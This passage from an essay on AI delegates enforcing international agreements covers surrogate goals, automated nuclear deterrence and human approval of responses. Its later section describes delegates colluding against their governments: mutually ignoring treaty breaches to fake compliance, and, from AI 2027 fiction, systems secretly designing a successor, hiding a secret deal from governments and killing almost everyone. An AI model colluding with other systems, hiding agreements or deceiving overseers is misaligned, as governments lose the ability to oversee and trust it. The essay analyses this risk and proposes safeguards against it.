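One defence against threats is a surrogate goal, another kind of safe Pareto improvement. A government would design its delegate to give slightly more weight to protecting some harmless target than to protecting what the government values. A rival seeking concessions would then threaten the harmless target. The delegate would concede as much as before, but if the rival carried out its threat, the government would lose nothing important. The rival would have to believe that the delegate really had this goal, which again requires reading a network's goals.

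The danger is greatest with weapons. Hammond and colleagues use Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", the automatic Soviet retaliation system mentioned earlier, to illustrate how a deterrent can leave little chance to stop an escalation once something triggers it. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) hypothesises that people will be more willing to back down when an automated launch system backs a nuclear threat. It also predicts that such threats will make people feel less safe, favour more military spending and support disarmament less. If these predictions are right, a state that automates its nuclear threat could win a concession but also provoke an arms race.

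Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend deciding which commitments AI systems may make, and keeping people involved in the most dangerous decisions. They acknowledge the drawback that some commitments are credible only to the extent that nobody can intervene. A state that cheats gains as much when the other government blocks the response as when nobody detects the breach, so the detection rates calculated earlier also limit how often a government can intervene. Even if State A's delegate detects every breach, State A's government can block at most half of the responses before cheating becomes worthwhile, or about one in 50 if undetected cheating is worth 100.

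For a training cap, though, requiring human approval may weaken credibility only a little if it applies only to the response. Once State B is breaking the cap, State A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by holding back, so its government has good reason to approve. Without a delegate, State A cannot credibly promise to keep the cap while State B does. Its delegate could therefore refuse oversized runs automatically, and lift the cap only if it had detected a breach and a person had confirmed it. Requiring approval weakens a threat of nuclear retaliation much more, because a government whose country already lies in ruins gains nothing by retaliating.

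Human approval also has weaknesses. A government that feels sure of its rival's honesty may dismiss a genuine alarm, as in Bagwell's argument. Its officials may also defer to the machine. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system targeted a British aircraft. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it, and both people aboard the aircraft died. An official asked to confirm a breach of the cap should have days to decide, and evidence from a source other than the delegate.

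Governments could also wait before making any binding commitment, which would give them time to find mistakes in the rule. But Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are possible only while the parties share the same uncertainty. Two states with equal chances of winning an AI race might both agree today to share the benefits, as insurance. Once one of them knows it will win, it has much less reason to sign.

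### Delegates that cooperate against their governments

The discussion so far assumes that each delegate serves its own state. Levine warns that agents able to read each other's code could instead collude against the people they represent, in ways those people could neither match nor detect. The reasoning that lets two FairBots cooperate on a training cap would let them cooperate equally well on another plan, even one that doesn't benefit their states.

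Training could give a compute-cap delegate's neural network a tendency that neither government wants, even though the delegate's hand-written code has no interests of its own. If engineers on both sides reward their networks for avoiding disputes, each network might learn to ignore borderline runs in the other country as long as the other network does the same. The governments would then see years of apparent compliance while both countries exceeded the limit.

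Two works of fiction from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe a much more extreme version of this risk. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) depicts American and Chinese systems that are far more intelligent than people and secretly pursue their own goals. In one of the story's two endings, the systems first encourage both countries to arm, then propose a peace treaty. Under the treaty, both governments replace their systems, overseen by international monitors, with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. But the old systems have designed Consensus-1 to serve their own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

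In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, three systems design a different Consensus-1. It enforces a public arms control treaty and a secret agreement to divide the resources of outer space. The Chinese system gets half and a rogue American system gets a quarter. The last quarter goes to a system loyal to the United States, to use for that country and its allies. The loyal system tells the White House about the secret agreement, while the other two hide it from the governments they deal with.

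The stories are fiction written to illustrate a risk, so they are not evidence of how likely it is. But as with any delegate, confirming that every chip runs Consensus-1 does not show what Consensus-1 will do. The governments in the stories also rely on the old systems to design the new one, so a shared arbiter like the one Leskelä considers would carry the same risk if the delegates helped build it.

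Kokotajlo and colleagues do not reject a jointly designed system. In an appendix to *AI 2027*, they argue that if people learn to make very capable AI follow a specification, they could make it follow a treaty too. If a state changed its mind when the joint system was running 30 per cent of its infrastructure, it would have to fight that 30 per cent as well as its rival. The treaty would therefore be very hard to break, which would be a disaster if the system had the wrong goals.

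A permit delegate that can only answer "authorise" or "refuse" has much less room to collude. The states could reduce the risk further by letting the delegates exchange only code and logs, and by having people or unrelated AI systems review the permits. Building both delegates from the same published model would make them easier to compare, but it might also make collusion easier, because two copies of a model may reach the same plan without communicating. Hammond and colleagues list the effect of similar training data on cooperation and collusion as an open question. Until researchers answer it, states whose delegates share a model should build any AI reviewers from a different one.
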